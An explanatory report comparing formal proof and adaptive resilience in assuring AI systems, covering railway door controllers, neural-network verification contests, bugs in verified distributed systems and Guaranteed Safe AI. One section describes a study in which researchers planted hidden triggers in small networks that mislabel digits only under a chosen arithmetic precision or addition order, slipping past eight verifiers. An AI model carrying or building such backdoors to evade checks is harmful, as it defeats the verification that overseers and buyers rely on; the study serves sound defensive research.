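# Formal guarantees and adaptive resilience in the assurance of AI systems

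## Proof before use and adaptation during use

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in use. Railways, airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals need it, and so does anyone who puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system in charge of something that can hurt people. There are two broad ways to get it. Engineers can prove, before the system enters service, that it stays within stated limits. Or an organisation can keep its people able to notice trouble, improvise and recover when something unplanned happens. The two approaches grew up in different fields, and they use several ordinary words, especially "resilience", in senses that are easy to confuse.

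### What a proof about a door covers

Some metro stations have doors along the platform edge to keep passengers off the track until a train is standing there. The Paris transport operator RATP wanted to try such doors on line 13 without modifying the trains, so the door controller had no direct link to a train. It had to use platform sensors to detect that a train had arrived, had stopped and was opening its own doors. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre, 2007), written by three engineers at ClearSy, describes how the company built the controller.

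A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For the Paris doors, the central safety requirement was that no forbidden opening ever arises between train and platform or between train and track. Roughly, the platform doors may open only while a train stands still in front of them with its own doors opening. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Testing, the familiar kind of verification, covers only the cases that somebody tries. A formal guarantee covers all the cases at once because it is a mathematical proof that, if the stated assumptions A hold, every behaviour of a model M of the system satisfies the specification S.

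ClearSy used the B method, which uses set theory and first-order logic to write and prove models. The engineers begin with an abstract model that contains little more than the required properties, then write increasingly detailed ones. At each level they prove two things: that the model's behaviour respects its stated properties, and that the model does not contradict the more abstract one above it. These requirements break down into many small statements called proof obligations. The Paris controller took about 3,500 lines of formal model and about 1,000 proof obligations. Software proved 90 percent of them automatically, and the engineers proved the rest in two days using an interactive prover. These proofs depend on the soundness of the method, meaning that any statement proved with it is true.

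The proof depended heavily on the models' assumption that the sensors would behave normally, undisturbed. A separate team handled disturbances in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use (the general term, which also covers claims other than safety, is assurance case). That team assigned a frequency to each kind of disturbance and calculated whether the whole system still met its target, a probability of failure below 10⁻⁷. An eight-month trial on three platforms then checked the frequencies, and higher frequencies than the team had assigned could have forced a redesign. The developers themselves reported that the doors served around 96,000 trains during the trial without a fault. The engineers still had to test the program code because no certified translator had produced it from the proved model.

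The proof was one part of a longer argument. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out that argument in eight steps for critical systems such as aircraft flight control. Engineers describe the environment, state the system's purpose, look for hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and assemble the assurance case. The fifth step, requirements validation, is easy to confuse with verification, but a door controller can meet its written requirements perfectly even when they leave out a hazard.

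### The design basis, and an event outside it

Because no one can design for everything, engineers define a design basis, the set of events and threats that a system must withstand. The term is standard in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* (2021) applies it to postulated accidents that a plant must survive without losing the equipment that protects public health and safety. Designers often set the design basis by choosing a justified worst case in each dimension. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the largest credible tsunami, where deciding what counts as credible is a judgement. The commission's entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* (2021) covers events that could happen but that designers did not take fully into account, because they thought them too unlikely. Analysts still study these events to learn what a plant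 could withstand.

The design basis for train doors might plausibly include a faulty sensor, a train that overshoots its stopping point and a coat caught in a door. It is less likely to include what happened at Clapham Common station in London on 5 May 2023. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), smoke and a smell of burning entered a train as it was leaving, and a passenger pulled the emergency alarm. The train stopped with two of its six cars in the tunnel and four beside the platform, and all its doors stayed shut. The driver could not open the doors beside the platform without also opening some in the tunnel. A member of staff on the platform could have opened the doors there one by one with a valve on the outside of the train, but thought this needed permission and kept radioing a supervisor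 without getting an answer. About four and a half minutes passed before the control room told the staff member to go ahead. By then passengers were smashing windows, and around 100 of the roughly 500 on board got out by themselves, through the windows or the doors between cars. A few reported minor injuries.

The rule "no door opens unless it faces a platform" held throughout the incident on the London train, while the people inside believed they were trapped in a fire. The London train is a different system from the Paris doors, and the investigators mention neither a formal proof of it nor a design basis. But they did list, as a possible underlying factor, that London Underground had not identified the risk of passengers evacuating themselves from a train only partly at a platform, although something similar had happened at Holland Park station in 2013. An event is outside the design basis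 if the designers and operators did not plan for it, even if it has happened before.

### Senses of resilience

"Resilience" is the usual word for coping with such events, but people mean different things by it. Practitioners use a definition from the book chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, which calls a system resilient if it can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance to keep performing as required. This definition is broad enough to cover some very different meanings. Woods (2015), an engineer at Ohio State University who helped found the field, sorted the uses of the word into four groups, and the first three matter most here.

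Rebound is the return to normal after a shock. Clapham Common station took about an hour and forty minutes to reopen, at 19:23. Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers already understand. The Paris controller gained some robustness by combining sensors based on different technologies, so that a disturbance affecting one kind was less likely to affect the others.

Woods himself favours the third sense, which he calls graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch performance when a surprise pushes a system past its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, which *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Before it collapses, a system reaches saturation, the point at which demands have used up everything it has to respond with. After a mass-casualty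 accident, for example, a hospital emergency room typically uses up its own slack and then needs staff, space and cooperation from the rest of the hospital. In an interview with the magazine Increment, *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods pointed to NASA's Mission Control, whose teams rehearsed anomalies constantly in the Apollo era. They did so more to get good at working together on unpredicted failures than to learn the answer to any particular one.

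(The fourth sense, which Woods, in the slides *Resilience is a Verb*, calls sustained adaptability, is the ability to go on adapting over many cycles of change.)

Adaptive resilience is the ability to keep working or recover when events fall outside the design basis, mostly through changes that people make at the time. It includes graceful extensibility and rebound from unplanned shocks, but not robustness to known disturbances. Bloomfield and Rushby make almost the same distinction, between resilience to design-basis events and resilience beyond them, and add that increasing the second may reduce the first. People rely on adaptive capacity to make these changes, which means skill, time, spare resources and the authority to use them. The assistant at Clapham Common was standing next to the doors with a working valve within reach, but lacked the authority to use it, or at least believed so.

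### Safety-I and Safety-II

A second pair of terms, Safety-I and Safety-II, comes from the same circle of researchers. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper for health care, defines Safety-I as the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. On this view, accidents happen because machines, procedures or people fail, and the job is to find the causes and remove them or put barriers in the way. People are seen as a hazard because they are the most variable part. Safety-II is the view that safety means as many things as possible going right under varying conditions. It recasts people as a resource, because their constant small adjustments keep the work going. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, a Safety-I investigation concentrates on the one failure, while a Safety-II study would also examine how the other 9,999 went well.

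This rests on a distinction between work as planned ("work-as-imagined" in the white paper) and work as done. Plans describe what should happen under normal conditions, but workers meet conditions that the plans left out. Hollnagel and colleagues mention health systems with more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and argue that staff who tried to follow all of them all the time would bring the system to a halt.

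The gap between written rules and daily practice can also do harm, as it did in the case of the London doors. The rule book allowed station staff to use the outside valve in an emergency without asking anyone. In daily practice the supervisor directed everything at the station, and the assistant followed that habit. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found no evidence that the assistant knew of the emergency rule.

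Safety-I is broader than formal proof. Its aim is that few things go wrong, which proof serves, but so do inspections, checklists and accident investigations, and most Safety-I work involves no formal proof. Hollnagel and colleagues want to combine Safety-I with Safety-II, while Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, denies that Safety-I resembles what safety engineers do.

### Four states of a critical system

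Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple model that engineers of critical systems use to decide where to focus their effort. A system is in one of four states: working, in error (something has gone wrong inside it but no harm has followed), failed safely, or failed with loss. Designers can try to keep the system out of the error state, return it to working without interrupting service, steer it into a safe failure if the error grows, and plan the recovery in case there is loss. The same model applies to each component within the system.

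Proof and adaptation bear on different moves between these states, though they overlap in the middle.

| Move | Example with platform doors | What proof before use can do | What adaptation during use can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working to in error | The controller registers a train that is not there | Rule out design mistakes as the cause, if the assumptions hold | Staff notice odd readings early |
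| In error to working | Other sensors contradict the false reading | Show that the backup logic handles each fault on a list | Staff diagnose a fault that is on no list |
| In error to failed safely | Doors stay shut and passengers wait | Show that the controller always reaches this state after a listed fault | Staff choose another safe state when the planned one is dangerous |
| In error to failed with loss | Doors open onto an empty track | Show that no listed fault leads here | Staff step in before anyone falls |
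| Either failure back to working | Rescue, repair, restart | Little, beyond checking a planned restart sequence | Most of the work |

Clapham Common belongs in the third row. The designers treated shut doors as the safe state because the hazard they had in mind was a person falling out. When there was smoke in the car, the shut doors became part of the danger. Whether a state is safe depends on which hazard is present, and a proof that the system always reaches that state does not cover a hazard that nobody wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers of AI for critical uses plan for all the moves in the picture, not only for staying in the working state.

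### Where the two traditions came from

Formal methods come from computer science. In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out logical rules for proving that a program does what its author intends, and later researchers turned such rules into methods that industry could use. RATP backed one of these, the B method, which dates from the late 1980s. Its first big success was the software of the driverless Meteor line in Paris, which opened in October 1998. Engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models and generated 86,000 lines of program code from them. Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody had found a bug in that code since the proofs, in testing or in nine years of service. From the mid-1990s a variant, Event-B, extended the approach from software to whole systems, including hardware and equipment.

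Resilience engineering began as a response to accidents. NASA lost three space missions in 1999, while under pressure to work "faster, better, cheaper". The preface to *Safety-II in Practice* traces the first noted use of the term to a presentation Woods gave to NASA in 2000, as the agency considered how to manage risky missions better. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and Woods advised the investigation. Experts first met to discuss resilience engineering in October 2004 in Söderköping, Sweden. Much of their evidence came from watching people work in places such as emergency rooms and control centres, a very different method from proving theorems about programs.

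### The open questions

The older practice of proof before use is harder to apply to AI systems. An engineer can explain in detail how a door controller works, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that nobody has comparably strong knowledge of how a system that learned its behaviour from data operates in a given case. This makes such a system difficult to specify and verify. The makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build into their products, also do not know the environment in which the model will run, so they cannot list its hazards or settle its design basis.

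What can anyone prove about a neural network, and what resources does the proof require? Why do systems with correct proofs still fail, and how do people restore a system after a failure that no plan covered? It is also unclear when strict rules protect those people and when they get in the way. A small, verified component might guard a large one that no one can verify, and strict permissions might similarly constrain AI agents that act on a user's behalf, but both ideas need evidence. So does the worry that automation erodes the skills of the people who must take over when it stops. An assurance argument that was sound at first may also become outdated as the system and its surroundings change. Finally, must an organisation that puts effort into guarantees give up some of its ability to adapt, or can it have both?

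## How a formal guarantee for a neural network is computed

Training sets a neural network's behaviour by adjusting thousands, millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, whereas engineers wrote the model of the Paris door controller by hand. After training, the network is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers into another, and people know how to prove things about fixed functions.

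The problem is usually to prove that a network's output f(x) satisfies a property P for every input x in a set X. The network f is the model, P is the specification, and "the input lies in X" is the assumption. Much of the research concerns robustness to small changes in an image. X then contains every image that differs from a given one by at most some small amount in each pixel, and P requires the network to give all of them the same label. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of such a set. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, a single picture has about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants.

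### Bounds on a very small network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The favourite function in verification research is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Two such units are enough to show the difficulty:

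f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let X be the set of inputs with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The claim to prove is that f is at most 0.3 everywhere on X.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a lower and an upper bound for the result of each operation in the network, one operation at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second range from the first gives an upper bound on f of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and a lower bound of −0.4. Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, the method cannot prove the claim.

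The claim is still true. Both units are active throughout X, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. For f to reach 0.4, x₁ would have to be 1.1 in one unit and 0.9 in the other at once. Interval bounds allow this impossible combination because they keep only each unit's range and not the fact that both units depend on the same x₁.

Linear bounds preserve that fact because they carry formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of numbers. In the last step x₁ cancels, so the bound on f is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is enough to verify the claim.

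The linear bound is exact here only because neither ReLU's input is ever negative. If the input z of some unit instead runs from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU bends within that range, and the tightest straight line that stays above it is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 that line gives 0.5, while the unit outputs 0. This slack carries into the next layer, where it combines with the slack from other such units, and in a deep network the final bounds can become useless. The line below the graph can be chosen in more than one way, and a method called α-CROWN tunes these choices automatically to tighten the final bounds.

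### Soundness, completeness and the price of both

A verifier is sound if it proves only true claims, and complete if it proves every true claim. Interval and linear bounds are sound because they always contain the true range, but incomplete because they may be too wide to prove a true claim, in which case the verifier returns "unknown". A verifier can also be complete without being sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" if it finds none. This program accepts every true claim, but also any false claim whose counterexamples it misses.

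Branch and bound makes a sound but incomplete method complete by splitting the problem until the bounds are tight enough. In the small example, it lets even interval bounds prove the claim. The first split divides X in two at x₂ = 0. Where x₂ ≤ 0, interval bounds now put f at no more than 0.2, so that half is finished. The upper bound on the other half is still 0.4, so a second split divides it at x₁ = 1. The bound on each of the resulting quarters is exactly 0.3, which is just enough to prove the claim across all three pieces.

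A verifier can also split on a unit instead of an input. It treats "z is positive" and "z is negative" as separate cases, and in each case ReLU is a straight line with no slack. But each further split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid nearly all of these because a single bound often settles a whole group of cases, but this is not guaranteed.

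The exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to run in time polynomial in the size of the network. A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester illustrates why. Manino encodes random logic puzzles as small ReLU networks. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each network can produce an output of 1 or more, under a side condition, exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

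### Collision avoidance as the standard test

The field's oldest common test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and the lowest of five outputs determines the advisory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, each of which restricts the output over some region of the inputs. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 claims. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

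Tools can now settle these claims easily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the field's annual contest, which allowed 116 seconds per claim. Three tools settled all 186 claims, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. The tools proved 139 claims. They refuted the other 47, about a quarter of what researchers had hoped to prove about these networks, by finding an input that breaks the property.

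Much of the entrants' success came from splitting. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds, and never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true claims.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The contest covered many other kinds of network, and α,β-CROWN, built by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, as the strongest tools have done for some years. Its results on five of the test sets give an idea of the range:

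| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Claims settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of the 18 claims about it let only a single pixel vary. The transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are tiny, yet the winner could not settle more than a third of the claims about them. Their designers had already cut them down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. They had also removed the claims that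 a simple linear method could prove immediately, so the remaining 123 are all fairly hard. Another test set includes image generators of up to 68 million parameters, some of them transformers, but only five inputs vary.

Training also affects how easily a network can be verified. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 claims, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. Two of the networks differed mainly in width. The wider one labelled 85.4 percent of the test images correctly, against 83.5 percent for the narrower. But the tool could certify only 60.3 percent of the images for the wider network, against 66.0 percent for the narrower, where certifying an image means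 that its label is correct and the tool has proved that small changes would not alter it. Timeouts account for some of that gap, as they affected 14.3 percent of the claims about the wider network and 6.6 percent of those about the narrower.

Language models are well outside this range. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16 and about two million times as many as the small vision transformers. Faster hardware might eventually narrow that gap, but a more basic obstacle is that it is not obvious what the set X should be when the input is text. For an image, X can be every picture within one brightness step of the original, which is easy to write down and at least somewhat meaningful. The natural counterpart for a language model is every prompt up to some length, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why checking them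 all by brute force is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one in the worst case. The paper therefore restricts X to sets of strings with a compact formal description, such as a grammar.

The sentence filters in the table use a different approach. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer sorts these lists into two classes, for instance according to whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. X is a box around the lists for a sentence and a collection of its paraphrases, and P requires the network to put every point in the box in the right class. The tools proved 418 of these claims and refuted 662. The proofs cover only the small network, so they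 do not show that the language model will place a new paraphrase inside the box.

### Wrong verdicts

All this assumes that the verifier is correct, but a verifier is a large program that may have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers scored as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which a Stony Brook University team built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, gave none and came second overall.

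These counts probably miss some errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the contest does not require tools to submit checkable proofs. A claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, 77 more than the winner. This may be real progress, but it is hard to be sure because the designers of that test set had already removed nearly all the claims with findable counterexamples. A program that answered "proved" every time would have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest.

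Rounding causes subtler problems. The three-piece proof in the small example ends with a bound of exactly 0.3. Standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot store 1.1 or 0.8 exactly and computes 1.1 − 0.8 as 0.30000000000000004, so a program would have to split once more. The order of operations also affects the result, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and that can change from run to run.

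*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. When the competition's organisers judged counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of answers scored as wrong rose from 55 to 437 for one tool and from 2 to 20 for another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance, on one fixed reference installation. This makes the scoring repeatable, but the reference installation still rounds its numbers, as any other computer does.

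### Sound on paper, unsound in use

Szász and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond borderline cases. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the output that the network would have in exact real arithmetic. It is practically sound if they enclose every output that the network can produce on the machine where it runs. Good verifiers have long rounded lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which keeps them theoretically sound despite rounding errors in their own calculations. But the deployed network also makes rounding errors, and even a verifier that computed with perfect precision would miss those, because its bounds would describe the network in exact arithmetic.

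Their proof needs only a sum of fixed numbers. Interval bounds enclose the deployed result if the verifier uses the same precision as the deployed network and adds the numbers in the same fixed order, but the guarantee no longer holds if the deployment may use any order. For example, if the verifier's order involves no rounding, its interval contains only the exact sum, and an order that does involve rounding can give a result outside it. Linear methods such as CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic on a plain sum, so they have the same weakness. A verifier could in principle search for the order that gives the most extreme result, but obvious candidates, such as adding from largest to smallest, do not always give it, and the researchers suspect that the search is NP-hard.

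To test whether differences in computer arithmetic matter in practice, researchers planted hidden components in copies of a small network that reads handwritten digits. Each component makes the network give wrong labels only when the arithmetic uses a certain precision or a certain order of addition. A modified copy reads 98.11 percent of the test digits correctly under one set of conditions and 0.11 percent under another. In one case, the only change was that the computer processed ten images at a time instead of one.

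The researchers then ran eight well-known verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three set-ups), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are parts of the tool that won the 2026 contest. A verifier passed if it never declared a tampered network robust.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Where it appeared | Set-ups that passed |
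|---|---|---|
| A precision other than the verifier's own | At the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools built on them passed the harder test. The researchers attributed this to luck, suggesting that the tools' bounds may be a little wider or that the tools may add numbers in a different order.

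The precision result is the most worrying, because the trigger is an ordinary engineering choice and every verifier missed it. The failure in the last row is only theoretical, since the hidden behaviour never appeared in any environment the researchers tried. All of these networks were built by an attacker, who needs to control the network and know something about where it will run. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding differences are usually tiny, and a claim with some margin, such as a true maximum of 0.2 against a limit of 0.3, will very likely still hold. But a proof is supposed to provide more than "very likely", and a company that buys a trained network may not know whether anyone has tampered with it.

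Szász and colleagues do not offer a working fix. They think a practically sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the deployment, ideally that it always performs the same operations in the same order, and then follow that order exactly. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error. PyRAT came third in the 2026 contest, and its developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but it was not among the eight.

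### What such a guarantee covers

A completed proof covers only the inputs in X, the property P and the arithmetic that the verifier modelled. Robustness proofs use a very small X, so a proof about one photograph and its near neighbours does not extend to the next photograph from the same camera. A certified accuracy of 66 percent means that separate proofs succeeded for 66 percent of the images in a particular test set. X can be much larger when the network is small enough. One set of claims in the 2026 contest covers every state within the stated limits of some simple control systems. The networks involved have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and have the physics of the system built in. Three tools settled all twelve of those claims. The results depend on the physics being right, and errors in such models are one reason systems with correct proofs still fail.

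Robustness requires only that the label stays the same, so a network can be provably robust on an image it mislabels. The two small vision transformers mislabel roughly four in ten unaltered test images.

The proof also does not establish that the inputs the network receives in service will belong to X, so engineers have to check this while the system runs. For ACAS Xu, even proving all ten properties would only restrict which advisory the network issues in certain situations. Whether the aircraft then stay apart depends on the sensors, on how the aircraft respond to the advisory, and on whether the ten properties cover everything that matters.

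## Why systems with correct proofs still fail

A system with a correct proof can still fail if the assumptions A are false, the model M leaves out part of the real system, or the specification S permits something harmful. For example, the proof for the Paris platform doors did not apply once something disturbed a sensor. A verification tool can also report a proof it never completed.

Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. It includes the specification, the verification tools, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and any unverified code. The name is slightly misleading, since people have to trust these components only because no one has proved them correct.

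### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for failures in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on which events happened and in what order, even though the network may lose, repeat or reorder their messages. Programmers find these protocols notoriously hard to get right. IronFleet (34,000 lines of code) and Verdi (54,000) implement protocols that make the copies behave like a single machine. Chapar (20,000) provides a weaker property called causal consistency, under which anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

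Verified code in such a system can send messages and write to disk only through a shim, a thin layer of mostly unverified code. The proof relies on a description of what that layer does.

The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, listed each system's assumptions, and tried to break them. They built a fuzzer, a program that deliberately creates awkward conditions. It repeated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors from the operating system. When the researchers found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in all.

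| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | The server assumes that one read from the network returns a whole request | The server crashes |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | The server clears its old snapshot of the data before the new one is safely on disk | A crash at that moment loses data |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | A computer that has fallen 500,000 requests behind asks to catch up | The computer that answers runs out of memory and crashes |
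| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires the server to carry out each request only once | A faulty server would pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool overlooks a message that the prover has crashed | Incorrect programs pass verification |

Of the eleven shim-layer bugs, eight were in Verdi and three were in Chapar. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none. Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang.

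Some of these bugs come from ordinary carelessness. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check whether a client's text contained any. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first. The server's replies then no longer matched the requests, and later reads returned the wrong values. The memory failure in the table is more instructive because it happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The function processes a list by calling itself once per entry. It gives the right answer with unlimited memory, but the proof did not cover how much memory the calls would use.

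The IronFleet specification failed differently because it did not require the server to filter out repeated requests. Networks can repeat messages, so a request to add one to a counter may arrive twice. IronFleet's server did filter out repeats, but when the researchers switched the filter off by changing seven lines, the altered server still passed verification. They then proved from the specification that one operation could leave the counter at any value.

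The worst tool bug, which resulted from two mistakes, could make IronFleet's build tool report a program as verified even if the program asserted something plainly false. The build tool ran a verifier on each file and read its printed output. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary followed by a crash message, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. The researchers noticed this because the prover that came with IronFleet could not start, as someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. A developer could have "verified" a whole system with no prover running. All the critical tool bugs were in the routine software around the core that handles proofs.

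### What the proofs removed

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the protocols during a study of more than eight months, but found none. They attribute this to redundancy. A programmer's mistake is enough to cause a bug in the unverified shim layer, but a protocol bug survives only if the specification or verifier also has a flaw that hides that particular mistake.

They also sampled a year of bug reports for four well-known systems without proofs: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 confirmed bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. This suggests that the proofs removed a kind of error that experienced teams still make. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones do far more and have far more users.

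Proving the protocols correct would still have left nearly all of the reported bugs in place, because only 12 of the 555, about 2 percent, were protocol bugs. About 390, or 70 percent, were in management tools and in the storage layer on each computer, and many features of the unverified systems had no counterpart in the verified prototypes. Bug counts don't measure harm, though, and one protocol bug that corrupts every copy of the data may matter more than dozens of faults in a management tool.

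Both readings seem right. The proofs worked where they applied, and the remaining bugs clustered at the edges of what they covered. The interface code in these systems was typically only a few hundred lines, so a team can test it thoroughly. The researchers built a toolkit that tests only the parts outside the proofs, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. However, they designed it after finding those bugs, so this result is weak evidence of how many new ones it would catch. The study also covered only three research prototypes and excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the provers' core.

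A second case comes from compilers, which translate source code into machine code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translation preserves what the source program does. Fonseca and colleagues report that an earlier team led by Xuejun Yang tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. An even spread would have been about 30 per compiler, though the comparison is rough because the number of bugs found depends on how hard the testers tried and how much each compiler does. Yang's team, too, concluded that verification reduces bugs but does not replace testing, because specifications are complex and seldom cover the whole path from input to final result.

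### Guaranteed Safe AI

A database server has a fairly clear task and interacts mostly with other computers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the wider world. The approaches it describes share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

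The result is a "quantitative safety guarantee", which can be an outright proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The verifier shows that P_W(the AI violates S) ≤ ε for every world model W in some set. For an AI that manages a power grid, S might forbid overloading any line, W might describe demand and equipment failures, and ε might be one in a million per day. A gatekeeper would block any of the AI's plans that lacked such a guarantee.

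The world model must include every effect that bears on the specification, but it does not have to be complete. Where feasible, it should overapproximate, which means allowing everything that could really happen, even if it also allows some things that could not. Interval bounds on a neural network work the same way and have the same drawback, since a range that is too wide proves nothing useful.

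The proof shows that the probability of violating the specification S is at most ε, but only within the model. If there is a probability δ that the real world does something the model does not allow, the real chance of a violation is at most about ε + δ. When ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, that bound is about one in a hundred, and further work on the proof will hardly change it. The verifier computes ε, but people have to estimate δ by other means. Neither number covers harms that S leaves out.

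### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson pressed these points in a long critique of formal verification as an approach to AI safety, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds did so in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overclaim. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, published a reply to both.

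Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs which treat its floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant because they ignore rounding. Ammann largely accepts this. The proposed guarantee concerns what the AI's outputs would do in the world model, so it doesn't require proving anything about the AI's parameters.

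A guarantee therefore depends heavily on the world model, which Dickson criticizes. Engineers verified that the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance had no internal flaws that would make it fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, Mars missions have failed about half the time and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they will not crash, despite years of heavy investment.

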